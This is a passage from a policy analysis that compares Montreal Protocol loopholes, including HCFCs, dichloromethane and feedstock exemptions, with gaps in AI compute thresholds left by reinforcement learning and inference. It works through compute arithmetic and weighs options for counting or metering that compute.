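Methyl chloroform levels fell quickly because the gas has an atmospheric lifetime of only six and a half years. Once emissions stop, about 14 per cent disappears each year, leaving roughly a fifth after ten years and a twentieth after twenty. ATSDR's *Chemical and Physical Information* reports a steady decline of methyl chloroform in the air. By the early 2020s, its global concentration was about a hundredth of its early 1990s peak. Carbon tetrachloride has declined more slowly. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that emissions from that region alone still did as much damage to the ozone layer each year as 6,600 tonnes of CFC-11.

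In 1989, a witness from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research asked Congress to replace the "chemical-by-chemical" approach with a policy for the whole class of ozone-depleting chemicals. Such a policy could have covered methyl chloroform and HCFCs from the start. But someone would still have had to decide which chemicals belonged to the class, and scientists in 1987 would probably have left out gases that last only a few months, because they believed very little of these gases reached the stratosphere.

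### Were HCFCs a loophole or a bridge?

Critics say the treaty ended the use of CFCs by letting the use of HCFCs, which also deplete ozone, grow. Defenders usually reply that the drafters intended this, because a substitute that was less harmful to the ozone layer and ready for sale would make it easier to abandon CFCs.

The Copenhagen terms support the claim of intent. As later tightened, they cap a developed country's HCFC consumption at its 1989 level plus 2.8 per cent of its 1989 CFC consumption, both weighted by ODP. A country that consumed 100,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1989 would get an extra allowance of 2,800 weighted tonnes. Because HCFC-22 has an ODP of 0.055, that allowance permits about 51,000 tonnes of it, enough to replace about half of the old CFC tonnage. Under the treaty, countries are also asked to keep HCFCs for uses that have no better alternative.

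It is much harder to show whether using HCFCs as a bridge ended CFC use sooner. The limits on CFCs did tighten. The 1987 treaty required only a 50 per cent cut, the London meeting then set a phase-out date of 2000, and the Copenhagen meeting moved it to 1996. But the ozone hole was getting worse in those years, and DuPont had already announced in 1988 that it would leave the CFC business by 2000. Either could have brought the phase-out forward without HCFCs.

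Switching to HCFCs could be worthwhile even if it ended CFC use only slightly sooner. By the treaty's weights, a tonne of CFC-12 does as much damage as 18 tonnes of HCFC-22. If HCFC-22 let a user give up CFC-12 one year earlier, that would offset 18 years of using the same tonnage of HCFC-22. But for a user who could have switched directly to a harmless substitute, every tonne of HCFC does extra damage.

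Some of the testimony for HCFCs as a bridge to newer alternatives came from companies with chemicals to sell, and the history of methyl chloroform is a reason to treat that testimony with caution. Dow called methyl chloroform a bridge too, and industry wanted to keep it until 2010, yet developed countries ended its production for most purposes in 1996. HCFCs may have been harder to replace in cooling, since soapy water can replace a cleaning solvent but not a refrigerant. A plastics industry spokesman also warned that controls on methyl chloroform, a raw material for some HCFCs, could make HCFCs scarce or too expensive. The deduction for feedstock met that objection, and two American producers planned to keep their plants open to supply HCFC makers.

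On this evidence, HCFCs were a deliberate temporary substitute in developed countries, with a limit from 1996 and an end date. This describes developing countries less well, because they had no binding limit on HCFCs until a freeze in 2013, more than twenty years after the chemicals were added to the list of "controlled substances". Until then, HCFC use could grow freely in much of the world despite the listing.

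### Dichloromethane, still off the list

Some former users of methyl chloroform switched to dichloromethane, also called methylene chloride. Each molecule contains two chlorine atoms but lasts only about six months in the air. Scientists long assumed that such "very short-lived substances" did little harm to the ozone layer.

World emissions of dichloromethane grew from 683,000 tonnes in 2011 to 1.04 million tonnes in 2019, according to *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations*. China's emissions grew by about as much as the world total, and its share rose from about a third to between 50 and 60 per cent. The main Chinese sources are in the industrial east, especially the Yangtze River Delta and the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

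The ban on methyl chloroform probably did not cause this growth. *The increasing threat to stratospheric ozone from dichloromethane* (Hossaini, Chipperfield and colleagues, 2017) cites a rough estimate that the world emitted 800,000 tonnes of dichloromethane a year in the early 1980s, before the Protocol. Emissions seem to have been lower in 2006, at about 637,000 tonnes, a decade after developed countries gave up methyl chloroform.

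Solvents account for more than 85 per cent of China's increase, but replacement coolants may also contribute, because manufacturers use dichloromethane to make HFC-32. Demand for coolants can raise dichloromethane production indirectly too. Chloroform is the raw material for HCFC-22, and factories make it in the same process as dichloromethane, in roughly equal amounts, so higher demand for either chemical increases production of both.

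Industry and independent scientists have disagreed about how much this matters. *Dichloromethane in the environment* (2017), a paper written for solvent makers, put the chemical's contribution to ozone depletion at under 1 per cent and called an increase unlikely. The 2022 scientific assessment of the ozone layer found that emissions were still growing and were depleting the ozone layer by about 1 Dobson unit. (A Dobson unit is the amount of ozone that would form a layer 0.01 millimetres thick at ground level.) The ozone column averages about 300 units, and at the worst point, around the year 2000, the world had lost about 5 per cent of it, or 15 units. One unit is nearly 7 per cent of that loss.

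Forecasts of how long dichloromethane will delay Antarctic ozone recovery depend heavily on how fast its concentration grows. In an atmospheric model run by Hossaini and colleagues, ozone over Antarctica returned to its 1980 level in 2065 if there was no dichloromethane. It returned 30 years later if concentrations kept rising at their 2004–2014 pace. A second model, which included climate change, gave a delay of 17 years. At the much faster pace of 2012–2014, ozone did not recover this century.

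Growth has since slowed, so these delays look less likely than the five-year delay expected if emissions stay at their 2019 level. Capping emissions at that level would not prevent any of that five-year delay.

The decline in controlled gases is still much larger than the rise in dichloromethane. Chlorine from controlled substances in the lower atmosphere was falling by about 15 parts per trillion a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's summary of the 2022 assessment. In the slower of Hossaini and colleagues' two growth scenarios, dichloromethane adds about 3 parts per trillion a year to the chlorine entering the stratosphere, which would offset roughly a fifth of that decline.

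So far the member countries have chosen to study the problem. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) records that they adopted a decision on very short-lived substances in October 2023. The treaty's technology panel included an update on these substances in its progress report (TEAP, 2024). Later in 2024, delegates were drafting a request for more information, according to IISD, which publishes the bulletin. China limits the dichloromethane content of some consumer products and its release from some industrial processes, but as of 2021 it did not limit total production or use.

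Delaying controls on dichloromethane does less harm than it did with CFCs. If emissions stopped, less than 2 per cent of the dichloromethane in the air would remain after two years, whereas about 98 per cent of the CFC-113 would. The countries can therefore wait to list dichloromethane, provided they keep measuring it and emissions do not return to their earlier rate of growth.

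## Counting computation after pretraining: reinforcement learning and inference

A compute total that covers only pretraining leaves out the compute used to train a model further with reinforcement learning, or to let the finished model compute for longer each time someone uses it. Both can make a model more capable, and either can substitute for more pretraining, much as methyl chloroform, which was not on the first list of controlled ozone-depleting chemicals, could substitute for CFC-113, which was. The EU and California count reinforcement learning towards their thresholds, but not the inference that a model performs for its users.

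### How a model learns from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as a sum with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical setup for mathematics. One round goes like this:

1. The model receives 48 problems and writes 16 attempts at each, 768 in all. An attempt can run to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and another 2,048 for the solution.
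2. A program scores every attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. For each problem, the program subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so a correct attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25.
4. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the above-average attempts more likely and the below-average ones less likely.
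5. The adjusted model writes the next 768 attempts.

Developers often split this work between two groups of chips, one writing attempts and the other updating the parameters.

Writing an attempt is inference, so it takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Learning from it takes the usual 6. If N is the number of parameters and G the number of generated tokens, then roughly:

Reinforcement-learning compute ≈ 8 × N × G

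The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier sections used 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in pretraining. If it writes 7 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from all of them, reinforcement learning adds 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.02 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold. Counting the parameter updates but not the writing of attempts would give a total of 9.2 × 10²⁴, just under the threshold.

Writing the attempts can take up a larger share of the compute than this. When all 16 attempts at a problem are right, or all are wrong, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Khatri and colleagues drop such problems from the update, but writing the attempts has already used compute. If half of the tokens in the example were dropped this way, writing would make up 40 per cent of the reinforcement-learning compute instead of 25 per cent.

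### How much training compute goes to reinforcement learning

Pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to a 2025 article by writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year.

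Few companies publish how they divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord roughly estimated the shares for several models from company charts. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, reports a disclosure that reinforcement learning for Cursor's coding model Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining the underlying model.

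| Model | Reinforcement learning as a share of pretraining compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 (2024) | About 1 per cent | Rough estimate by Ord |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 3.75 per cent | Chip hours, cited by Khatri and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | About 20 per cent | Outside estimate reported by Epoch AI |
| OpenAI o3 (2025) | About 10 per cent | Rough estimate by Ord |
| xAI Grok 4 (2025) | About 100 per cent | Chart in xAI's launch video, as read by Ord |
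| Cursor Composer 1.5 (2026) | More than 100 per cent | Company disclosure, reported by Digital Applied |

The two DeepSeek figures are hard to reconcile, although DeepSeek is unusually open about its training. The higher figure assumes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for 2 trillion generated tokens, which matches the 8 × N × G formula with the 37 billion parameters the model uses on each token. The lower figure is based on 100,000 hours of H800 chip time. An H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so 100,000 hours could supply no more than 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

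In practice they would supply far less, because writing text one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent of their peak speed in reinforcement learning, compared with 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining. On that assumption, the 100,000 hours would supply 0.6 to 2.4 per cent as many operations as pretraining used. R1 went through more stages than R1-Zero, so the figures do not describe exactly the same training. Still, the estimate of about 20 per cent for R1 may be too high, and counting tokens can give a very different result from counting chip hours.

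Reinforcement learning compute could not keep growing at its 2025 rate for long. While it was 1 per cent of pretraining compute, a developer could multiply it by ten and raise total training compute by only 9 per cent. Once the two are equal, as Ord points out, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. Reinforcement learning compute has nevertheless continued to rise, and Kourabi and Patel (2026), chip industry analysts, credited it with the major capability gains of the preceding months. By November, Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, was warning that complete post-training at the frontier was growing beyond the resources of open research, as pretraining had in early 2023.

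A model can fall below a compute threshold even when the count includes post-training and reinforcement learning. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, that the figure covers both. One reply pointed out that the company's largest models may still have used more. The models below 10²⁶ FLOP fall short of California's threshold even under its inclusive definition. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone could miss capable models, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), by the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

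### What the extra operations buy

OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 probably share the same pretraining. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, GPT-4o answers 48 per cent of the questions correctly, while o1 at its highest setting answers 77 per cent. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o scores 50 per cent and o1 scores 95 per cent. Researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI estimate that o1's reasoning training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and that spending the same compute on further pretraining would hardly have changed the scores.

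Anthropic's December disclosure contains a similar comparison. Developers measure the success of pretraining by its loss, a number that falls as the model gets better at predicting text. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Test settings varied between models, so small differences in the index mean little, but a 12-point gap is harder to explain that way.

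A model trained to reason also writes much more before it answers, and some of these gains come from that extra writing rather than from the training itself. Ord compared Claude 3.6 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, its reasoning successor, and found that reinforcement learning gave only a modest improvement when both wrote answers of the same length. Most of the gain came from the newer model's ability to make good use of reasoning about 30 times as long. The developer pays for the training once, but the longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer.

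Ord also estimated how quickly the returns diminish. On a competition mathematics test, 100 times more inference raised o1's score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need a 10,000-fold increase to match a 100-fold increase in inference.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes the 10,000-fold figure. It rests on a handful of points from OpenAI's charts, which omit the absolute amounts of compute, and methods have probably improved since. The experiments by Khatri and colleagues support this objection. They spent more than 400,000 chip hours comparing training recipes and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

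Score = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the score before reinforcement learning, C is the compute used for it, and A is the ceiling that the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The ceiling varied from recipe to recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer alone raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, a score that the old recipe could not have reached with any amount of extra compute.

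This makes it hard to give reinforcement learning its own weight, as the Protocol does for each gas. A tonne of halon-1301 does about the same damage whoever releases it, but the value of a reinforcement learning operation depends on the recipe, how much the developer has already spent and how good the model was to begin with.

A limit on pretraining alone would not cover reinforcement learning. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies slow down at common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that the loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. A limit on loss alone could lead developers to do more of it, which Kaplan warned would bring risks to alignment and safety.

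### Using inference in place of training

The simplest way to spend more on inference is to let the model reason for longer. Another is repeated sampling, in which the model makes many separate attempts and someone, or some program, picks the best. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance in 300. More attempts do not help if the model cannot solve the problem at all, and they help little if nobody can tell which attempt succeeded. A program can test 300 versions of a piece of code, but picking the one sound plan out of 300 for a laboratory experiment may take an expert and a laboratory.

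Teams of AI agents divide a large job among many copies of a model. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Wilson Lin of Cursor describes a swarm of agents that built a web browser from scratch. The browser worked as a proof of concept but was far from polished.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives the most direct estimates of how much inference can substitute for training compute. For a model with the most efficient balance of size and training data, using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute per request makes up for about 100 times less training compute. Beyond that, general capabilities usually level off, but in mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times more inference compute makes up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less training compute.

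These rates are rough. They draw partly on experiments with a coding system from 2022, and Pistillo and Villalobos caution that the experiments were not designed to measure savings in training. Later evidence is broadly consistent with these rates. In Ord's comparison, 100 times more inference commonly raised reasoning models' scores on a test from about 20 to 80 per cent, although scores levelled off sooner for some combinations of model and test.

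Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, finds that some models improve with more inference compute only up to the largest amount they used on any one task in training, while others keep improving well past it. The ability to improve past that amount is more recent, and Tillman expects better management of long texts and larger teams of agents to extend it.

A developer can also plan for heavy inference before pretraining starts. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) finds that the best model for repeated sampling is smaller and trained on more data than the usual rules recommend. Halving the parameters (N) and doubling the tokens (D) leaves 6 × N × D unchanged. Two models can therefore have the same official total even though one is much better suited to heavy inference.

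Extra computation per token isn't always worthwhile. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) tests a design that sends each token through some of the model's layers twice. In a model with 0.8 billion parameters, this raised the training operations per token by 16 per cent. After 5 billion tokens of further training, a matching model without the loop needed 18 per cent more tokens to perform as well, so the loop had saved only slightly more training computation than it added. This saving did not offset the extra computation at inference, which recurs with every token the model processes.

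Some tasks cannot be completed by increasing inference alone. Epoch AI's reply to Ord gives the example of many of the long software tasks used by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. Earlier models could not complete them with any amount of inference, so developers had to do more reinforcement learning first. The extra training did not remove the need for heavy inference, because the new models still needed long, expensive runs to finish the tasks.

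A technique called test-time training makes the legal distinction between training and inference less clear. Before answering a question, the system updates its parameters on the examples that come with it. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) applies the technique to 400 visual puzzles, training afresh for each one. Test-time training made up about 76 per cent of the measured compute, and pretraining 24 per cent. A rule that counts every operation that updates parameters would seem to include test-time training. But the updates happen once the model is in use, each set of updates serves only one question, and the total compute grows with the number of questions, as it does for inference.

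### When the exchange saves money

Suppose a developer can build either of two systems with the same abilities. One takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ to answer a query. The other takes 10²⁴ to train, but needs 10¹⁷ for each query to do as well. The developer of the second system saves on training and pays more each time someone uses it. The saving runs out after

(10²⁶ − 10²⁴) ÷ (10¹⁷ − 10¹⁴) ≈ 10⁹ queries

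A service with 100 million daily users who each ask ten questions would use 10²⁶ FLOP in a day, as much as the developer saved. A thousand queries would use only 10²⁰ FLOP, a millionth of that amount.

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumptions. A model trained efficiently with a hundredth of the compute has about a tenth of the parameters, so each token takes a tenth as much compute. If a thousandfold increase starts from that lower level, a query takes 10¹⁶ FLOP, and inference uses up the training saving after about ten billion queries. Measured in chip hours, the break-even point comes sooner if chips are idle more during inference than during training. If inference runs at 10 per cent of peak speed and training at 25 per cent, the original example breaks even after about 400 million queries.

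At these rates, the exchange is not worthwhile for a mass-market chatbot. Pistillo and Villalobos make the same point more generally, and accept that the loophole may be less of a problem than they feared.

But a query that uses 10¹⁷ FLOP would cost less than a dollar. At a tenth of peak speed, it would take one H800 chip about 17 minutes, and Epoch AI assumes that chips rent for between $1.50 and $3 an hour. Someone looking for a flaw in a bank's software could afford thousands of such queries. Cost therefore discourages the exchange mainly for ordinary, high-volume uses, and does little to discourage a few dangerous ones.

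Inference is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's reply to Ord estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini generated about 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for that score, but each token cost more, so the overall cost fell only about threefold. Some of the apparent progress may reflect small models that do better on tests than in real work. The chips are improving too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

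### Did regulation cause the shift?

The evidence suggests that developers shifted to reinforcement learning and inference for technical and commercial reasons. According to Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, developers turned to reinforcement learning in late 2024, after the growth of pretraining had stalled. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown explains in his lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026) that training had become very expensive while a ChatGPT query without reasoning still cost less than a cent, so inference was cheaper to expand.

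The dates fit this account better than evasion. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024. At the end of that year, according to Pistillo and Villalobos, no known model had crossed the American threshold of 10²⁶, so it had given developers no reason to change how they trained models. About 20 models had crossed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but its duties did not apply until August 2025. Moving computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning would not have lowered a developer's total in the EU anyway, since the total includes both.

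The leading companies are also still trying to improve pretraining. According to Radar Digital, METR estimates that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Better algorithms could explain some of this acceleration, so it does not prove that pretraining runs have grown.

The shift looks like ordinary leakage, in the terms used for the ozone record. Methyl chloroform also grew at first for reasons other than the Protocol, and it still needed a limit. No public evidence rules out regulation as one of a company's motives. A rule that covered only pretraining would create a stronger incentive to shift.

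### Ways to count or limit it

The easiest fix is to count reinforcement learning in full, including attempts that the developer discards. Developers can log the tokens a model generates, so this would add little paperwork. The EU leaves out the reward models that score the attempts, and counting them would take more work. But the writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI warn that a plain sum of pretraining and post-training becomes a worse guide to capability as post-training grows, because it counts all operations equally even though some add much more capability than others. They suggest researching better measures, and combining compute with evaluations or company-wide rules.

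Pistillo and Villalobos would bring inference into the training total by converting it at the estimated exchange rate. Take a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP whose normal inference cost is 10¹¹. If the developer raises that to 10¹⁴, a thousandfold increase, the rule treats the model as if it had used 100 times the training compute, or 10²⁶, and it crosses the EU threshold. (Their own example raises the figure to 10¹⁵, which is a ten-thousandfold increase, although they call it a thousandfold one.)

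They acknowledge that, under their own proposal, regulators would have to watch models trained with as little as 10²² or 10²³ FLOP in mathematics and coding, where inference can replace the most training compute. There are hundreds of such models. Another problem is that the amount of inference depends on how a model is used. One customer may ask for a short reply and another may run the same model for a week, and if the weights are public, the developer can't control either use.

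A usage trigger would put duties on the company running the model once a customer's inference passed a set amount. In a survey of twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference, Ansari examines whether this could work. Fifteen of the twenty already rely on technology in commercial use. All four providers in the survey report the tokens used in each request, count hidden reasoning tokens separately, and can limit how fast a customer uses a model. No commercial technology measures the energy used by each request.

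That technology exists to bill and manage customers, and it is much weaker against people trying to defeat it, for example by spreading queries over many accounts. Ansari finds none of the twenty mechanisms adequate against a state that runs the models itself and has the skill to falsify its records. Monitoring each query also raises a privacy objection, because it reveals far more about individual users than monitoring a training run does. Nobody meters a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own machines. The ozone treaty's members can wait to list dichloromethane because it disappears from the air within a few years, but downloaded weights persist, so a late rule on inference would miss every copy already in circulation.

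A usage trigger also tends to apply to the wrong customers. Suppose it applied above 10²⁰ FLOP a day, or about 700 million tokens on the 70-billion-parameter model, which uses 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A large translation business might exceed that, while someone making 900 of the 10¹⁷-FLOP queries described above would not. A limit on each task would fit the danger better, but a team of agents can divide one task into many small requests, and the provider may not be able to tell that they belong together.

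The remaining option is to test what a model can do at stated inference budgets. A law could require the developer to run its dangerous-capability tests at 10¹⁴, 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ FLOP per task and report all the scores. At the chip speeds and prices used above, a task at 10¹⁸ FLOP costs roughly $4 to $8, so a thousand would cost less than $10,000, but a single task at 10²² FLOP would cost more than $40,000.

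If the score is still rising at the highest budget tested, the developer has not found the model's limit. Tillman expects this to happen more often as models learn to use more compute per task than they did in training. The test conditions also have to specify which tools the model can use, because OpenAI's o3 scores much higher with tools and an adversary would supply the best available.

Such tests come too late to decide which models need attention before training, so that decision would still require a threshold on training compute. But they would measure the effect of inference directly, without an exchange rate that varies from task to task. The budgets would need regular revision. If costs fall five- to tenfold a year, a capability that takes $50,000 of inference when a model is released will take $500 to $2,000 two years later. A test limited to what an attacker could afford at release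 would miss that capability.

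## Deducting feedstock: chemicals used up in making other chemicals

AI laws have never counted the inference a model performs for its users, whereas the Montreal Protocol originally counted feedstock. The 1987 text subtracted only destroyed chemicals, and member countries later decided to deduct feedstock too. They deduct the whole amount a factory uses, including the part that escapes before or during the reaction.

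### How feedstock left the count

Government experts discussed feedstock in Nairobi in March 1988, before the treaty took effect. According to the UN Environment Programme's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988), several wanted to leave out controlled chemicals that manufacturers transform into something else, unless one country had first exported them to another. Others replied that the treaty made no distinction by purpose. They regarded conversion as a form of destruction, which meant the member countries would have to approve the methods. One expert warned that the technology should not allow significant emissions.

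Treating conversion as destruction would probably have kept the losses in the count. At a second meeting, in The Hague that October, a working group suggested that the credit for destroying a chemical should equal the reduction actually achieved. It also recommended excluding feedstock from production, as UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1988) records. Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of a chemical for conversion and 430 tonnes escape. The country would get credit for 9,570 tonnes under the destruction rule and the other 430 would count, whereas none would count under the feedstock rule.

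The working group's draft excluded chemicals "entirely used by that Party" as feedstock, but members could not agree on whether a manufacturer could claim a credit for converting an imported chemical.

The member countries adopted the exclusion in Helsinki in May 1989, without the words "by that Party". They presented it as a clarification of the existing definition, so no amendment was needed. According to UNEP's *Report Of The Parties To The Montreal Protocol* (1989), feedstock uses would not need the members' approval, although destruction technologies still did. Each country was to set up its own accounting procedures.

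At that point the treaty controlled only CFCs and halons. The exclusion became much more important when negotiators moved to control carbon tetrachloride, because manufacturers used most of it as feedstock. In March 1990, UNEP's *Report of the Legal Draft Group on Amendments to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) proposed limits on carbon tetrachloride but no change to the definition of production. By the end of June, the London meeting had adopted both the limits and a change to the definition. The amendment, in UNEP's *Annex II* (1990), subtracts from production "the amount entirely used as feedstock in the manufacture of other chemicals". It also requires countries to report feedstock use separately, so the quantities are still recorded even though no limit applies to them.

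A strict reading of "entirely used" would rule out almost every factory, since a little of the chemical always escapes or fails to react. In 1992 the member countries agreed, in UNEP's *Decision IV/12*, that "insignificant quantities" left over from unreacted feedstock, or emitted while a product is made or handled, are not controlled substances. They did not specify how much was insignificant. They urged one another to minimise these emissions and asked the treaty's technology panel to estimate them by March 1994.

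The panel's estimate therefore came almost five years after the Helsinki decision. Winn (2026) reports in the MIT News article *A regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery by years* that the decision to exempt feedstock rested partly on industry estimates of leakage. Companies may have offered such estimates in 1989, but the panel's estimate can only have been a reason to keep the deduction, not to adopt it.

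### Two assumptions that failed

The panel put emissions at about 0.5 per cent of production. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces this figure to an estimate for well-designed and well-managed existing facilities. The figure is therefore likely to be too low for the average plant.

Luke Western, who co-wrote the study, told Winn that people believed companies "would essentially be leaking their profits" if feedstock escaped, which was another reason to expect small losses. But a company gains from fixing a leak only if the repair costs less than the lost chemical is worth. If carbon tetrachloride sold for $1,000 a tonne, a plant losing 430 tonnes a year would have no commercial reason to spend more than $430,000 a year to prevent the loss.

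Second, the panel assumed that feedstock emissions would fall between the mid-1990s and 2000. This was reasonable at the time, because developed countries were about to stop making CFC-11 and CFC-12, the main chemicals made from carbon tetrachloride. Few people expected other controlled chemicals to become important feedstocks.

Feedstock use in 2024 was 2.63 times its 2000 level, according to the country reports that Reimann and colleagues cite. The current loss estimate of 3.6 per cent is 7.2 times the assumed 0.5 per cent. Together, these figures imply that about 19 times as much feedstock escaped in 2024 as would have escaped in 2000 at the assumed rate.

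### Why replacement coolants and plastics need more feedstock

Much of this growth comes from replacing other controlled chemicals. Manufacturers make several HFCs from ozone-depleting feedstock. As the treaty's limits on HFCs tighten, companies are replacing them with hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which break down quickly in the air. Carbon tetrachloride is a raw material for some HFOs, which is the main reason its use as feedstock grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year between 2014 and 2024.

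Plastics are the other main source of growth. Factories turn HCFC-22 into the plastic used in non-stick coatings, and HCFC-142b into a plastic used in electric car batteries. These products contain no free HCFC, so selling them does not add to a country's calculated level.

The table shows the growth rates that Reimann and colleagues assume in their main projection. The last column applies their loss rates and the treaty's ODPs to 10,000 tonnes of each chemical, to make the chemicals comparable. Actual quantities differ widely.

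| Feedstock | Main products | Assumed change in production | ODP-weighted tonnes lost per 10,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon tetrachloride | HFOs and related coolants | Up 4 per cent a year to 2034, then level | 473 |
| CFC-113 and CFC-113a | Plastics, HFC-134a, other chemicals | Up 2 per cent a year to 2034, then level; falling for HFC-134a | 288 |
| HCFC-22 | Non-stick plastics | Up 4 per cent a year to 2050 | 20 |
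| HCFC-142b | Battery plastics | Up 6 per cent a year to 2034, then 4 per cent to 2050 | 23 |
| Halon-1301 | Insecticides, medicines | Up 4 per cent a year to 2050 | 3,600 |
| Methyl chloroform | HCFC-142b | Down 6 per cent a year to 2050 | 36 |

At these rates, HCFC-142b production for feedstock would more than triple by 2050.

Some ozone-depleting chemicals also form by accident. Factories that make HFC-125, another coolant, produce small amounts of CFC-115, and carbon tetrachloride forms during the manufacture of PVC. Reimann and colleagues include such by-products in what they call feedstock emissions, although they are not feedstocks. The CFC by-products have no use in current production, so manufacturers might be able to separate and destroy them.

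### How much escapes

Suppose a country's factories make 10,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride and use all of it as feedstock. The treaty counts zero. At the loss rate assumed in the 1990s, the damage would be

10,000 × 0.005 × 1.1 = 55 ODP-weighted tonnes

Reimann and colleagues use a rate of 4.3 per cent for carbon tetrachloride, which gives

10,000 × 0.043 × 1.1 = 473 ODP-weighted tonnes

The official count would be zero in either case. With NOAA's newer ODP of 0.87 instead of the treaty's 1.1, the second figure would be 374.

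The general loss rate of 3.6 per cent consists of 2.5 per cent lost when a factory makes the feedstock, 0.5 per cent in distribution and 0.6 per cent when another process converts it. More than two-thirds of the loss occurs before the chemical leaves the plant that made it, so a rule aimed only at the companies that convert feedstock would miss most of it. The panel once expected the whole chain to lose 0.5 per cent, the same as the current figure for distribution alone.

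Two estimates based on different data support this rate. Comparing emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements with reported production gave losses of 2 to 4 per cent for feedstocks other than carbon tetrachloride. The technology panel later reached 3.6 per cent by adding up estimated losses at each stage.

The higher rate for carbon tetrachloride is less certain. Between 2010 and 2023, the world still emitted several tens of thousands of tonnes a year, although the treaty had ended uses that release it. Feedstock losses of 0.5 per cent, together with PVC by-products and old landfills, could not explain that much. Researchers raised the feedstock loss rate to help close the gap, so the rate could be too high if they overlooked another source. They attributed only part of the gap to feedstock, and the study's projections for 2022 include another 21,000 tonnes of emissions from old sites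 and unexplained sources.

Halon-1301 is the most disputed case. The technology panel has discussed a loss rate of 26 per cent, but Reimann and colleagues found the evidence inconclusive and used 3.6 per cent. The chemical has an ODP of 10, so at the higher rate ozone recovery would take another four years.

### A seven-year delay

The study compares three scenarios. In the business-as-usual scenario, factories keep losing feedstock at current rates. In the low scenario, they lose 0.5 per cent of it from 2024 onward, and in the zero scenario they lose none. All three include emissions from old equipment and other sources.

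| Scenario | Emissions of feedstock chemicals from all sources in 2050, in CFC-11 equivalent | Return to the 1980 level |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 63,000 tonnes (range 55,000 to 75,000) | 2073 (range 2072 to 2077) |
| Low | 30,000 tonnes | 2066 |
| Zero | 15,000 tonnes | 2065 |

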